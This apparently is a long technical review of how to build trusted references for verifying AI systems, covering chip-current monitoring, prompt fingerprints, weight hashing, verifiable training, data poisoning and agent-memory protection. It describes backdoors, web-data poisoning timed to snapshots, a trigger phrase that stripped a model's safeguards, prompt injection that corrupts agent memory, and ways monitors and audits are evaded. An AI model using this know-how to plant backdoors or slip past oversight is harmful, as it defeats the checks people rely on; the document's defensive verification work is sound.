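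An inspector can check for silent failures with a positive control, a run of known training that the monitor should flag. The blinded monitor in the table flagged 0.17% of undisguised training, while the working one flagged 100%, so a single control run would have exposed the failure. But after the 90 seconds of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training and missed the best-hidden run entirely. The control therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as the disguised training does.

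In the contaminated case, the check failed because the operator controlled the chip while the inspector was recording. Nobody tampered with the recordings afterward, so perfect timestamps and write-once storage would not have helped. A reference captured on the suspect's own equipment is only as good as other people's control over that equipment during the capture. Kimpson says inspectors need recordings made while the operator can't train, and compares the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors must first establish that the warhead they use as a template is real.

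An AI agent that schedules jobs on the chips could easily fit in a 90-second job of its own. During capture, people should therefore start the machine from software the agent has never been able to change, disconnect it from the network and run only the listed jobs. The inspector could instead record on separate chips of the same type, but would then have to show that the recordings also apply to the suspect's chips. Recordings from the same chip also vary over time. In a rough check, a reference from about four minutes of one day's text generation flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own recording. Kimpson therefore recommends capturing over several sessions.

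### Fingerprints of a model's behaviour

Many people can use an AI model only through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. They can't attach a probe, and the company that runs the model may not offer attestation, but they can record the model's behaviour as a reference. An investigator sends a fixed set of prompts, each many times, and records how often each answer comes back. Later the investigator repeats the process and compares the frequencies. Each prompt must be repeated because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

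Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) review earlier work on such fingerprints in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. One method distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts. However, most of these methods are meant to identify which of several models is answering, and an anchor has to reveal small changes within one model. Another study they cite found that methods based on software alone are unreliable for detecting subtle model substitutions.

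They also explain why a model's name can't replace a fingerprint. Let $r(i;c)$ be the configuration that a user reaches with the name $i$ in circumstances $c$, such as a date and a region. A configuration includes the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters and the software that runs the model. The name is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same for every $c$ in $C$. Without that stability, someone reading last month's safety test can't tell whether it applies to today's system.

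In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it unusually agreeable, then reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

OpenAI's interface returned a more specific label with each answer, a "system fingerprint" that was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, keeping the account, prompt and settings the same. Each name had between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Four of the names included a date, which many researchers take to mean a fixed version, but even the dated name with the fewest labels had 37.

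These results show that a user can't rely on the label to confirm that a model is unchanged, but they don't show that the weights or even the answers changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the label covers, and a new label might reflect only different hardware or a routine software update. A constant label wouldn't have proved much either, because the provider chooses it. OpenAI has since marked the feature as deprecated.

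### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a stored prompt asks for the name of a colour, and the model answered "blue" 60% of the time at capture. The investigator wants to notice if the share falls to 50%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of answers needed from each date is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

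The values 1.96 and 1.28 come from the bell curve and correspond to the two chances. With $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, the sum in square brackets is 0.49 and $n$ is 515. If the share falls only to 58%, the investigator needs about 12,700 answers from each date, because detecting a shift one fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many answers.

The investigator has to collect the first batch before any compromise and can't add to it afterwards. Collecting more new answers only partly makes up for a small stored batch. With 250 or fewer stored answers, even an unlimited number of new ones would not give a 90% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 50%, because the original share would still be too uncertain.

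Using many prompts improves coverage but increases the risk of false alarms. With 100 prompts, an unchanged model would fail about five tests by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the investigator could allow each prompt only a 0.05% chance, but would then need about 1,110 answers per prompt, or 111,000 on each date. A test that pools small shifts across all the prompts may need far fewer answers if the change affects many of the prompts.

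The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If the provider runs a model in several configurations, as OpenAI's changing labels suggest, a thousand answers collected in one afternoon may mostly come from a single configuration. The next afternoon's answers could then differ even though nobody has changed the model. Spreading the capture over several days reduces this problem, as it does for recordings of current.

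### Models that recognize the test

A provider that knows the stored prompts can adjust a changed model until it answers them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no prompt-based method can defeat an adversary who has optimized against it. They suggest publishing some prompts, so that anyone can repeat the test, and keeping others secret. If the answers to the public prompts still match the reference but the answers to the secret ones have changed, the provider has probably adapted to the test. The secret prompts also need to look like ordinary traffic and arrive from different accounts and places.

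Each use of a secret prompt gives the provider another chance to recognize it, so the investigator has to replace secret prompts regularly. The replacements for an anchor can't be new, because only prompts recorded before the compromise have trustworthy answers to compare with. The investigator must therefore record a large reserve of prompts when capturing the anchor and use a few at a time. If the model is the suspect, it receives every prompt and might recognize a test from its style without anyone's help.

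Ristea and Mavroudis propose attestation for cases where a provider may want to conceal a change. The provider would run the model in a protected area of its processors, commit to the weights and settings when the model starts, and sign each answer with a key tied to them. The weights could stay secret, but attestation requires the provider's cooperation and fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. For researchers who want to know whether a model has drifted, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend fingerprinting, since it works today without anyone's permission.

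### What a match proves

If an attestation report matches the reference, the listed software and data had exactly the expected contents when the machine loaded them, provided the hardware measures and reports correctly. If the supply current matches, that is evidence that the chip was doing the expected kind of work while the probe was attached. If a model's answers to the stored prompts match, any change to the model either didn't affect those answers or affected them too little to detect.

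Three hypothetical changes show how far apart these findings can be. The verdicts in the table are what one would expect from the way each method works, since none of the studies compared the methods directly:

| Change | Attestation at loading | Supply current | Stored prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone installs weights of the same size with a backdoor | Mismatch, if it covers the weights | Probably a match | A match, unless a prompt contains the trigger |
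| An intruder alters the running program so that it adds a hidden instruction to every prompt | Match | Uncertain | Probably a mismatch, if the instruction affects the answers |
| The operator trains another model on the same chip, using approved software | Match | Probably a mismatch | Probably a match |

If the answers to the stored prompts have changed, the investigator can't tell from the answers alone whether somebody altered the weights, the system prompt or the software around the model.

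## References for model weights and training data

An investigator who can read a model's weights can hash them and compare the result with a hash stored at capture, rather than infer a change from the model's answers. This works for a finished model, whose weights should stay the same. During training the weights keep changing, so she needs a record of how each state led to the next. Whether the weights were sound at capture depends largely on the training data.

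### Finished weights and their conversions

A hash comparison is most useful against a model swap, in which someone with access to the serving machines replaces the approved weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. In a blog post that preceded the *AI Integrity* report, Banerjee points out that this attack bypasses every precaution taken with the training data. The report, by Banerjee and Aarne, recommends periodic hash checks, which would expose the swap. It also recommends requiring several people to authorize deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches an approved checkpoint.

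The check is quick even for very large models. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at two bytes each. At 1 GB a second, one processor would hash them in 33 minutes, and a hundred processors could each hash a part and combine the results in a tree within about 20 seconds. The reference has to cover every file that affects the weights in use. Many fine-tuned models consist of a large base model and a small adapter, a file of corrections that the software adds to the base weights, so a hash of the base model alone would miss a change to the adapter.

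Legitimate conversions break the match too. Before serving a model, developers often store its weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory, which is called *quantisation*. For example, a simple 4-bit method might divide the weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 by a common scale of 0.1 and round the results to 7, 3, −1 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies these numbers by 0.1 and gets 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. The new file is about a quarter of the size and has a different hash. Nobody can recover the original weights from it, because different values such as 0.31 and 0.33 both become 3.

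The developer can still connect the two files by recording the conversion. The record should contain hashes of the original weights, the conversion program, the result, and any sample text the program used to choose its scales. It should also list the settings, the random seed and the type of processor. A second person then repeats the conversion on a machine that the suspect system can't reach. If the output's hash matches the one recorded for the result, the served file comes from the approved original.

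A different processor may round a few borderline values the other way. The second person could then compare the files weight by weight and accept differences of one rounding step, but an attacker could hide a change made up of many such differences. Keeping the program and a processor of the same type as the original is safer, because the conversion can then be repeated exactly.

Even a faithful conversion may change how the model behaves. Someone who knows the rounding method could choose original weights that pass every test and misbehave only after rounding. Auditors therefore need to test the converted model, which is the one people will use.

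### Repeating part of a training run

Training computes new weights from old ones. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe the standard method, in which each step subtracts a small correction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights before step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which measures how the model's average error on the current batch of data changes with each weight. $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nearly every weight changes slightly at each step, so the hashes of two checkpoints differ whether or not anyone has tampered with the run.

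Comparing checkpoints can still reveal crude damage. Banerjee notes that developers routinely save snapshots and record the error at each one, so random noise added to the weights would appear as a sudden jump in error. He also suspects that developers in a hurry skip these checks. A backdoor may not show up this way, because it need not affect the error on ordinary data.

A stricter check is to repeat a segment of the run. The verifier loads a stored checkpoint, feeds in the same batches in the same order with the same random seeds, and compares the resulting weights with the next stored checkpoint. She needs a description of the whole computation, fixed in advance. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a description can contain a hash-tree root for the dataset, hashes of the starting weights, the final weights and the run's settings, and the public random seed.

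Repeating every segment would cost as much as training the model again, so the verifier picks some at random. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give the chance of catching a fabricated run. If a share $s$ of the segments is false and the verifier repeats $k$ of them, she finds at least one false segment with a probability of at least

$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

If a tenth of the segments are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If one in a hundred is false, the same chance requires 299 checks. But if an attacker has altered only one segment out of 10,000, 299 checks will miss it 97% of the time.

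The trainer mustn't know in advance which segments the verifier will check. In SciCheck, he first commits to the checkpoints of an epoch (one pass through the data) by publishing the root of their hash tree. The verifier then draws segments using a number that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. If the total number of draws is fixed and the verifier reveals them one epoch at a time, a trainer who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

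Repeating a segment of training also uses the declared code. If an AI agent wrote that code and hid a flaw in it, the repetition will reproduce the flaw and the weights will match. The check shows only that the declared code and data produced the weights, so people have to examine the code and data separately.

### Arithmetic that differs between processors

An honest repetition can fail to match because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format often used for AI. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

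AI chips add thousands of products at once, and different chips group them differently. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Over a training run, such differences can add up until the weights and the model's behaviour are noticeably different. The order of operations can also vary between runs on the same chip unless the software keeps it constant.

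Verifiers can allow for this by accepting a small distance between the recomputed weights and the stored ones. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance by repeating segments of the verifier's own run, and measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. However, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the check reduces millions of weights to one distance, so several different checkpoints may fall below the threshold. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the tolerance to make tiny but harmful changes.

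An auditor who can repeat training exactly doesn't need to set a tolerance for differences in the results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round the intermediate results and share the rounding decisions with the auditor. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Badash and colleagues object that the trainer needs a lot of space to store all the rounding decisions.

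Their own method leaves the training run unchanged. They worked out how Nvidia's chips order and round their additions, then wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. It reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit in every test, across three chip generations and three number formats. The auditor only has to know which chip the trainer used. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in training, but an exact repetition also requires the other operations to run in the same order. An ordinary processor is also much slower than an AI chip, which limits how many segments an auditor could repeat.

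### Proofs of training

Jia and colleagues proposed a way for trainers to prove that they trained a model, for instance in an ownership dispute. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work disproved this by constructing logs that pass the check with less computation.

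Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how to verify which data produced a model. They added two safeguards. The trainer commits to the random seed in advance, and so can't search for a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also relies on a model's tendency to briefly fit recent training examples unusually well. If the trainer claims that a batch came just before a certain checkpoint, that checkpoint should do better on the batch than on similar data it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught every known attack in the proof-of-learning literature.

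The second safeguard shows that the model saw the declared data, but the model may also have seen other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) tested the method in *Training Witnesses* and found that it doesn't reliably detect added data. That is a serious gap for an anchor, because poisoning usually means adding data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two requirements: running the declared work must produce the claimed result, and nobody should be able to make a declaration that passes without having run the work.

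Cryptography offers a much stronger guarantee but requires much more computation. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a trainer can convince an auditor that he carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the weights or the data and without the auditor having to repeat the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every arithmetic step of a training update. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a single update of a trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours, and a training run may have 100,000 updates. *OVIG* (2026) also describes these systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

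Some proofs take less computation because they certify less. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the trainer proves that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on certain texts. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the auditor can choose the texts. But a model with a backdoor can reach the same score, and the proof will still be valid, if none of the texts contains the trigger.

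Liu and Sharma's own system records every update and repeats 1% of them as a check. After each update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors, hashes the much smaller result, and enters that hash in a signed chain with a hash of the batch. On a model of 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace training data in amounts large enough for poisoning. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model of 100 million parameters without changing its stored summary, and detected every attempt they graphed.

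Liu and Sharma spread their data attacks evenly over the run, which favours random checks. If 250 updates contain undeclared data, checking 1% of all updates catches at least one of them 92% of the time, but if a single update contains all of it, the chance is 1%. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge or copy that program. An AI agent with full control of the machine could try to do either. A model with a trillion parameters is also 500 times larger than any they tested.

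Faster checks look only at summary statistics. Nguyen and colleagues record more than a dozen numbers for each batch, including one that measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. If an attacker reverses the sign of a share $s$ of the gradient, this number is multiplied by $(1-2s)^2$, so reversing a quarter of the gradient leaves a quarter of the normal value. The statistics exposed strong tampering of this kind, but none of the detectors could recognize a fabricated run that replayed genuine statistics, which only rerunning segments of training could catch. In 2,700 runs with small models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the combined system wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

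### What checkpoints cost to keep

Banerjee and Aarne say that a comprehensive record of how a model was made requires a snapshot at every training step. Each snapshot might include the weights before and after the step, the gradients, the random seeds and the data. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

The weights alone are not enough to resume a run. Common training methods also keep a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of its gradient, at four bytes each. That adds 12 bytes to the two for the weight itself, so a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB. For a run of 100,000 steps, the totals are:

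| What the developer keeps | Storage |
|---|---|
| Full state at every step | 1,400,000 TB |
| Full state every 1,000 steps | 1,400 TB |
| Weights only, every 1,000 steps | 200 TB |
| A 32-byte hash of the full state at every step | 3.2 MB |

Saving the full state every 1,000 steps is affordable for a company that can train such a model, but repeating the segment between two saves then means rerunning 1% of the whole run. Weights alone are enough for an audit or for putting an old model back into service, but repeating a segment exactly requires the full state.

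Nguyen and colleagues save space by having the trainer delete an epoch's checkpoints once the verifier has drawn her segments from it. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. It suits a verifier who only wants to know whether the training was done honestly, but deleted checkpoints can't be used for recovery or examined later with better methods.

If the training is exactly repeatable, a developer can also recreate a missing checkpoint from the one before it and check the result against its stored hash. This makes hashes stored at every step far more valuable, because the developer can recompute any state and verify it. The developer needs the training data to do this. A hundred trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) take up roughly 400 TB at four bytes each, less than the full checkpoints.

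### Auditing an earlier checkpoint

Developers can also use stored checkpoints to look for faults. Banerjee and Aarne want them to test every checkpoint automatically, after pre-training (the long first phase, on a huge collection of text), during post-training (the later phase, on smaller and more selective data) and at stages in between, and to keep a signed record of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. If a late checkpoint shows a harmful behaviour, investigators can search the earlier ones for its first appearance, using bisection if their test is reliable.

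An earlier checkpoint may be easier to audit because a less capable model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested or to hide a goal of its own. If the checkpoint passes, auditors can trust it more than the finished model and concentrate on the data and code used after that point.

An earlier checkpoint may not be clean either. Its lower ability is some reassurance against a scheming model, but none against an ordinary backdoor, which requires no planning. Someone could have put poisoned text in the first week's data. The only checkpoint that certainly contains no learned behaviour is the one before the first training step, when the weights are random. Anyone can regenerate those weights from the seed, and if the trainer committed to the seed in advance, he couldn't have picked it for some hidden purpose. But to recover from this checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat the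 entire run.

A developer could also leave checkpoints with outsiders, who would audit them again when better methods exist. Investigators could then follow up a suspicion that arises three years later. Theft is an obvious risk because a full set of weights is extremely valuable, so the developer could encrypt the copies and divide the key among several holders. A later audit also can't prevent harm that happens before it, and by then the model may have written code, advised people and helped to train its successors.

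The auditors would learn more if the developer had also kept the training data. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. An ordinary backdoor's trigger must be somewhere in the data, so running all of it would set off the backdoor. The auditors might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, though Banerjee thinks few kinds are truly dangerous. The method would take roughly a third as much computation as the original training, and it works only if nobody has removed the poisoned text from the stored data.

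### Data poisoned before capture

Training data is the easiest place for an outsider to corrupt a trusted reference before it is recorded. Most pre-training text comes from public websites, where an attacker can plant text without breaking into the developer's systems. The developer then hashes, timestamps and locks away a dataset that already contains the attack.

Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents could put a backdoor into models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

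Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data. At 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, but those 287 million tokens would still be only 0.00029% of the dataset. The calculation is more a warning than a forecast, because it extends the result to a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, but a skilled attacker would write documents that it tends to miss.

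Backdoors of this sort have already appeared in released models. According to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" removed the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. The model had learned from X posts full of instructions for bypassing safeguards, written by a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee found no sign that the researcher had planned this, and stresses that outside attackers have little control, because their text may be filtered out and post-training may remove its effect.

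An attacker can time a change to a source so that it ends up in the captured data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two weaknesses that allow this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages later. An attacker who gains control of a page after it is listed can change what users download from then on. Other datasets are snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows the snapshot schedule can edit a page just before it is captured, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers remove it from the site within minutes.

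These two attacks need different defences. If the list includes a hash of each page, recorded when the list's compilers first looked at it, a page substituted later won't match. Many harmless pages won't match either, because websites change often, so it is better to store the pages themselves. A hash doesn't protect against an edit made before the snapshot. To guard against such edits, the compilers could take snapshots at unpredictable times, or include only text that has stayed on the site for several weeks.

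For data the developer already holds, Banerjee and Aarne propose write-once storage, regular rehashing and a log of every filter or change applied. For web pages, they want the source address and time recorded. They also suggest planting known malicious samples, because if the filters miss them, someone may have tampered with the filters. These measures protect the dataset from the moment of capture, and the log helps investigators find out when a bad document arrived and what else came from the same source.

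### Models with a secret loyalty

If auditors could reliably find a hidden behaviour in finished weights, the origin of the data would matter less. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested audits on models they had built with a known fault. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to commit acts such as violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

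The fault appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary prompts, the models' word choices hardly differed from the original's, so a behavioural fingerprint made from everyday questions would probably have shown no change.

Auditors used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. When they didn't know the politician, they detected nothing in any of the models, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. An automated auditing agent did no better. When the auditors knew the politician, the detection rate was at most 17%.

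Lamerton and Roger mention several limits. With only 30 answers per combination, a true detection rate of a few percent could easily appear as zero. The behaviour was so narrow that it often failed to appear even when an automated auditor was told exactly what to test for. An attacker who wants a more dependable effect might be easier to catch. They also didn't use methods that examine the weights directly, which might work better.

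Checking the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how suspicious 100 conversations from the training data were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. This is a strong reason to preserve the data along with the weights. But even at 3.125%, a sample of 100 can be expected to contain about three poisoned conversations. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, with 250 documents and no filter, about one token in 350 million is poisoned. A sample of that size would almost certainly contain no poisoned data, and reviewers would have to search the whole dataset.

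### Data written by other models

Some poisoned data looks harmless to any reader. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. As Banerjee recounts, the student came to prefer owls, although that data contained no mention of them.

The effect appears only when teacher and student come from the same base model. A plausible reason is that the numbers carry slight traces of the teacher's weights, and these traces push a student's weights in the same direction only if those weights are similar. An outsider's model is therefore unlikely to pass on a trait to a developer's model in this way. But the condition is often met inside a company, where developers may fine-tune a model on text produced by another version of it.

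Suppose a developer finds that somebody corrupted its model in July, restores the June checkpoint and trains it further on a file of practice problems. If the corrupted model wrote those problems in August, the June checkpoint could acquire the fault, since both versions have the same base. A person reading the problems would see nothing wrong. The developer therefore has to exclude from training everything the corrupted model produced, including data that passed every filter.

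That requires a record of lineage. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to note which model generated each piece of synthetic data, and to take special care with data from the model being trained. The developer can then list all the descendants of a corrupted model, instead of discarding all synthetic data from July onwards to be safe. Training a new base model from fresh random weights should interrupt subliminal learning, but openly harmful content, such as insecure code, can influence any model trained on it.

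Harmless-looking training data can corrupt a model in other ways too. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on facts about the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's evil Terminator. The training data contained no example of the bad behaviour, so running that data through the finished model might never expose the fault. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting such backdoors or subliminal learning, and cite an attack called Phantom Transfer that got past filters even when the defenders knew its exact target.

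### Text from before language models

Text captured before any language model could have written it can't contain a model's output, so it avoids one of these problems completely. This is the rule of counting from first write access, applied to the written record. The cutoff depends on how strict one wants to be. ChatGPT made machine-written text common after November 2022, but earlier models were already producing readable paragraphs in 2019.

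The date on a web page is no better evidence of its age than a file's timestamp. A claim that a copy dates from 2015 is convincing if a library holds the copy on paper or microfilm, or if someone outside the AI system's reach recorded a hash of it at the time. Many digital collections have neither, so readers have to trust whoever has been storing them about their age.

Developers could use such text to train a model that isn't derived from any other model. It would know nothing of recent events and would lack the synthetic data and feedback that make current models useful, so it would be a poor replacement for one. It might still serve as an independent helper, for instance by rating suspicious documents, because a corrupted modern model couldn't have passed anything on to it. Old text also provides a baseline for measuring how writing on the web has changed since.

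Training data collected before 2019 offers much weaker protection against human attackers than against AI systems. People were already publishing propaganda, spam and vulnerable code long before then, and a model will learn from all of it. A deliberate backdoor is unlikely, because people had less reason to plant triggers for language models that didn't yet exist, but nobody has checked these collections document by document.

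A modern model can also influence a new model trained on old text if the developer uses the modern one to correct scanning errors, remove duplicates or choose the best documents. To avoid this, the developer would have to do that work with simple programs that people can inspect, and keep the unprocessed originals so that others can repeat it.

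## References for agent memory and instructions that change in normal use

An agent's memory is useful only if it keeps changing, unlike a finished model's weights, which should stay the same, or a training dataset, which a developer can freeze at capture. A trusted reference for that memory starts to go out of date with the agent's next note, and one false note can mislead the agent for months. Self-state, which includes the agent's memory, instructions and configuration, is the hardest case for a trusted reference because a compromised agent keeps the write permission it needs for its normal work.

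### Why a harmful write can look normal

Suppose the office agent adds 60 characters to its memory file on Wednesday afternoon. The new line might be the date of a client meeting or a claim that management has approved an outside address. Either way, the operating system records the same account adding the same amount of text to the same file.

Chen and colleagues describe this with a function $\pi_O(x)$, which stands for everything that a security rule learns about an operation $x$. In their analysis, that means the account, the file, the type of operation and details such as its size. A rule can't distinguish an attacker's operation $a$ from a legitimate operation $\ell$ when

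$$\pi_O(a) = \pi_O(\ell).$$

It then has to allow both or block both. A rule with more information, such as the text itself or the agent's current task, might distinguish them.

Some attacks on self-state make changes that the agent never needs to make in normal use. The office agent, for example, never needs to edit its own instruction file, so a ban on such edits could have blocked Wednesday's forwarding rule without interfering with the agent's work. The false note in the memory file is harder to stop, because taking notes is part of the agent's job.

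### The attack runs and the normal runs

Chen and colleagues tested how far an operating system can protect self-state. Their attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent reads, without ever logging in to the machine. They assume that the agent obeys and then acts for the attacker with its own permissions. They trust the core of the operating system and exclude attacks on the model's weights or training.

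The researchers ran openclaw-core, a lightweight agent program based on the personal assistant OpenClaw, on Linux. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, malicious text in a message, a file or a tool's output led the model to write something harmful into its self-state. In the other 20, the researchers made the changes directly from the agent's account, for instance by deleting a file or removing permission to read it. Removing read permission can do as much harm as rewriting the file, because some agents start without their instructions if they can't open them. Removing the permission also leaves the file's hash unchanged, so an anchor for self-state has to record permissions as well as contents.

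For comparison, the researchers set aside 60 normal runs that they hadn't used to build or tune the detectors. These covered 20 tasks, each run three times, in coding, research, system operations and general assistance. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of the 60 runs.

### Blocking changes to a memory file

An attacker can change a file in several ways, so Chen and colleagues tested five protections for a memory file against six operations:

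| Protection | Operations it blocked | Operations that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | Overwriting, adding text, cutting the file short | Replacing it with another file, deleting it, restoring write permission and overwriting it |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | The same three, and restoring write permission | Replacing it, deleting it |
| Linux's "immutable" setting | All six | None |
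| AppArmor, which restricts what a program may do | All six | None |
| Landlock, a similar Linux feature | All six | None |

On Linux, the right to replace or delete a file comes from the folder that holds it. If an administrator makes a file read-only but leaves it in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can still replace or delete it.

The three protections that blocked all six operations also blocked an update the operator had approved. An office that used one of them all the time would keep its memory file secure, but its agent couldn't remember anything new. The tests covered one file and six operations, so there may be ways around these protections that nobody tried.

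### Detecting changes afterwards

If the agent has to be able to write, a detector might still recognize harmful changes afterwards. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors, including these five:

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files with a stored snapshot | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
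| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN, which models the links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| A decision tree trained on the size and timing of writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE works much like Tripwire and is the most direct use of an anchor in the table. It raised 32 false alarms, one for each normal run in which the agent had updated its self-state. It reported a change whenever there was one and never otherwise, so the false alarms came from frequent harmless changes, not from errors in the comparison. If one session in a thousand were an attack and the other rates stayed the same, AIDE would raise about 534 alarms per thousand sessions, and only one of them would be for an attack.

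The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it needs a write with a measurable size, so it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks, of which it caught 15. UNICORN's totals in the table are smaller because its analysis failed on some runs. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because the 60 normal runs cover only 20 tasks. For AIDE, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 73%.

Detailed activity records didn't separate attacks from normal work either. The researchers compared 21 attack runs with 21 matching normal ones, and in every run they could identify the changed file and the program that had changed it. Where the malicious text came from a file, they also looked for a link between reading that file and writing to self-state. They found one in 12 of 13 attacks and in all 13 matching normal runs. The agent is meant to read documents and take notes, so the link isn't suspicious. It can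 still help with repairs by showing which notes may have come from a bad document.

### Restoring a file and losing later work

Recovery matters more because neither blocking nor detection was selective enough. Chen and colleagues kept two sets of backups, one under a separate principal and one under the agent's own account. Both restored the file after ordinary corruption, but only the set under the separate principal survived an attack that destroyed every backup the agent could reach. In eight further attacks, that set restored the exact contents every time.

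The researchers took a snapshot, made one legitimate update, corrupted the file and then restored the snapshot, so they already knew which copy was clean. Every restoration also removed the legitimate update.

The researchers counted changes in 236 normal sessions to see how much work a rollback might remove. The agent changed nothing in 86 of them. It changed about one part of its self-state per session on average, with averages ranging from 0.15 in coding to 2.09 in system operations. These figures understate the loss from restoring a week-old copy of a busy memory file, because the count is the same whether the file has gained one note or a hundred.

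All the tests used one agent program on Linux. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty, though not the same error rates, on Windows and macOS, where an agent would also use one account for good and bad writes. There is less evidence on attacks that unfold over months. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found that the studies they examined covered persistent and long-running threats less than other kinds.

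### Making an update a separate decision

In most agents, permission to write to a file is also permission to change future behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose treating an update to self-state as a security decision of its own. They suggest three ways to do this but haven't tested any of them.

One option is to limit memory writes to a separate update step. For example, the agent might draft notes during the day but only be able to write to its memory during a fixed step in the evening. Any write at another time would then be suspicious, and the administrator could capture an anchor just before each step. However, the drafts may already contain the attacker's text, so a person or an automated system still has to examine them.

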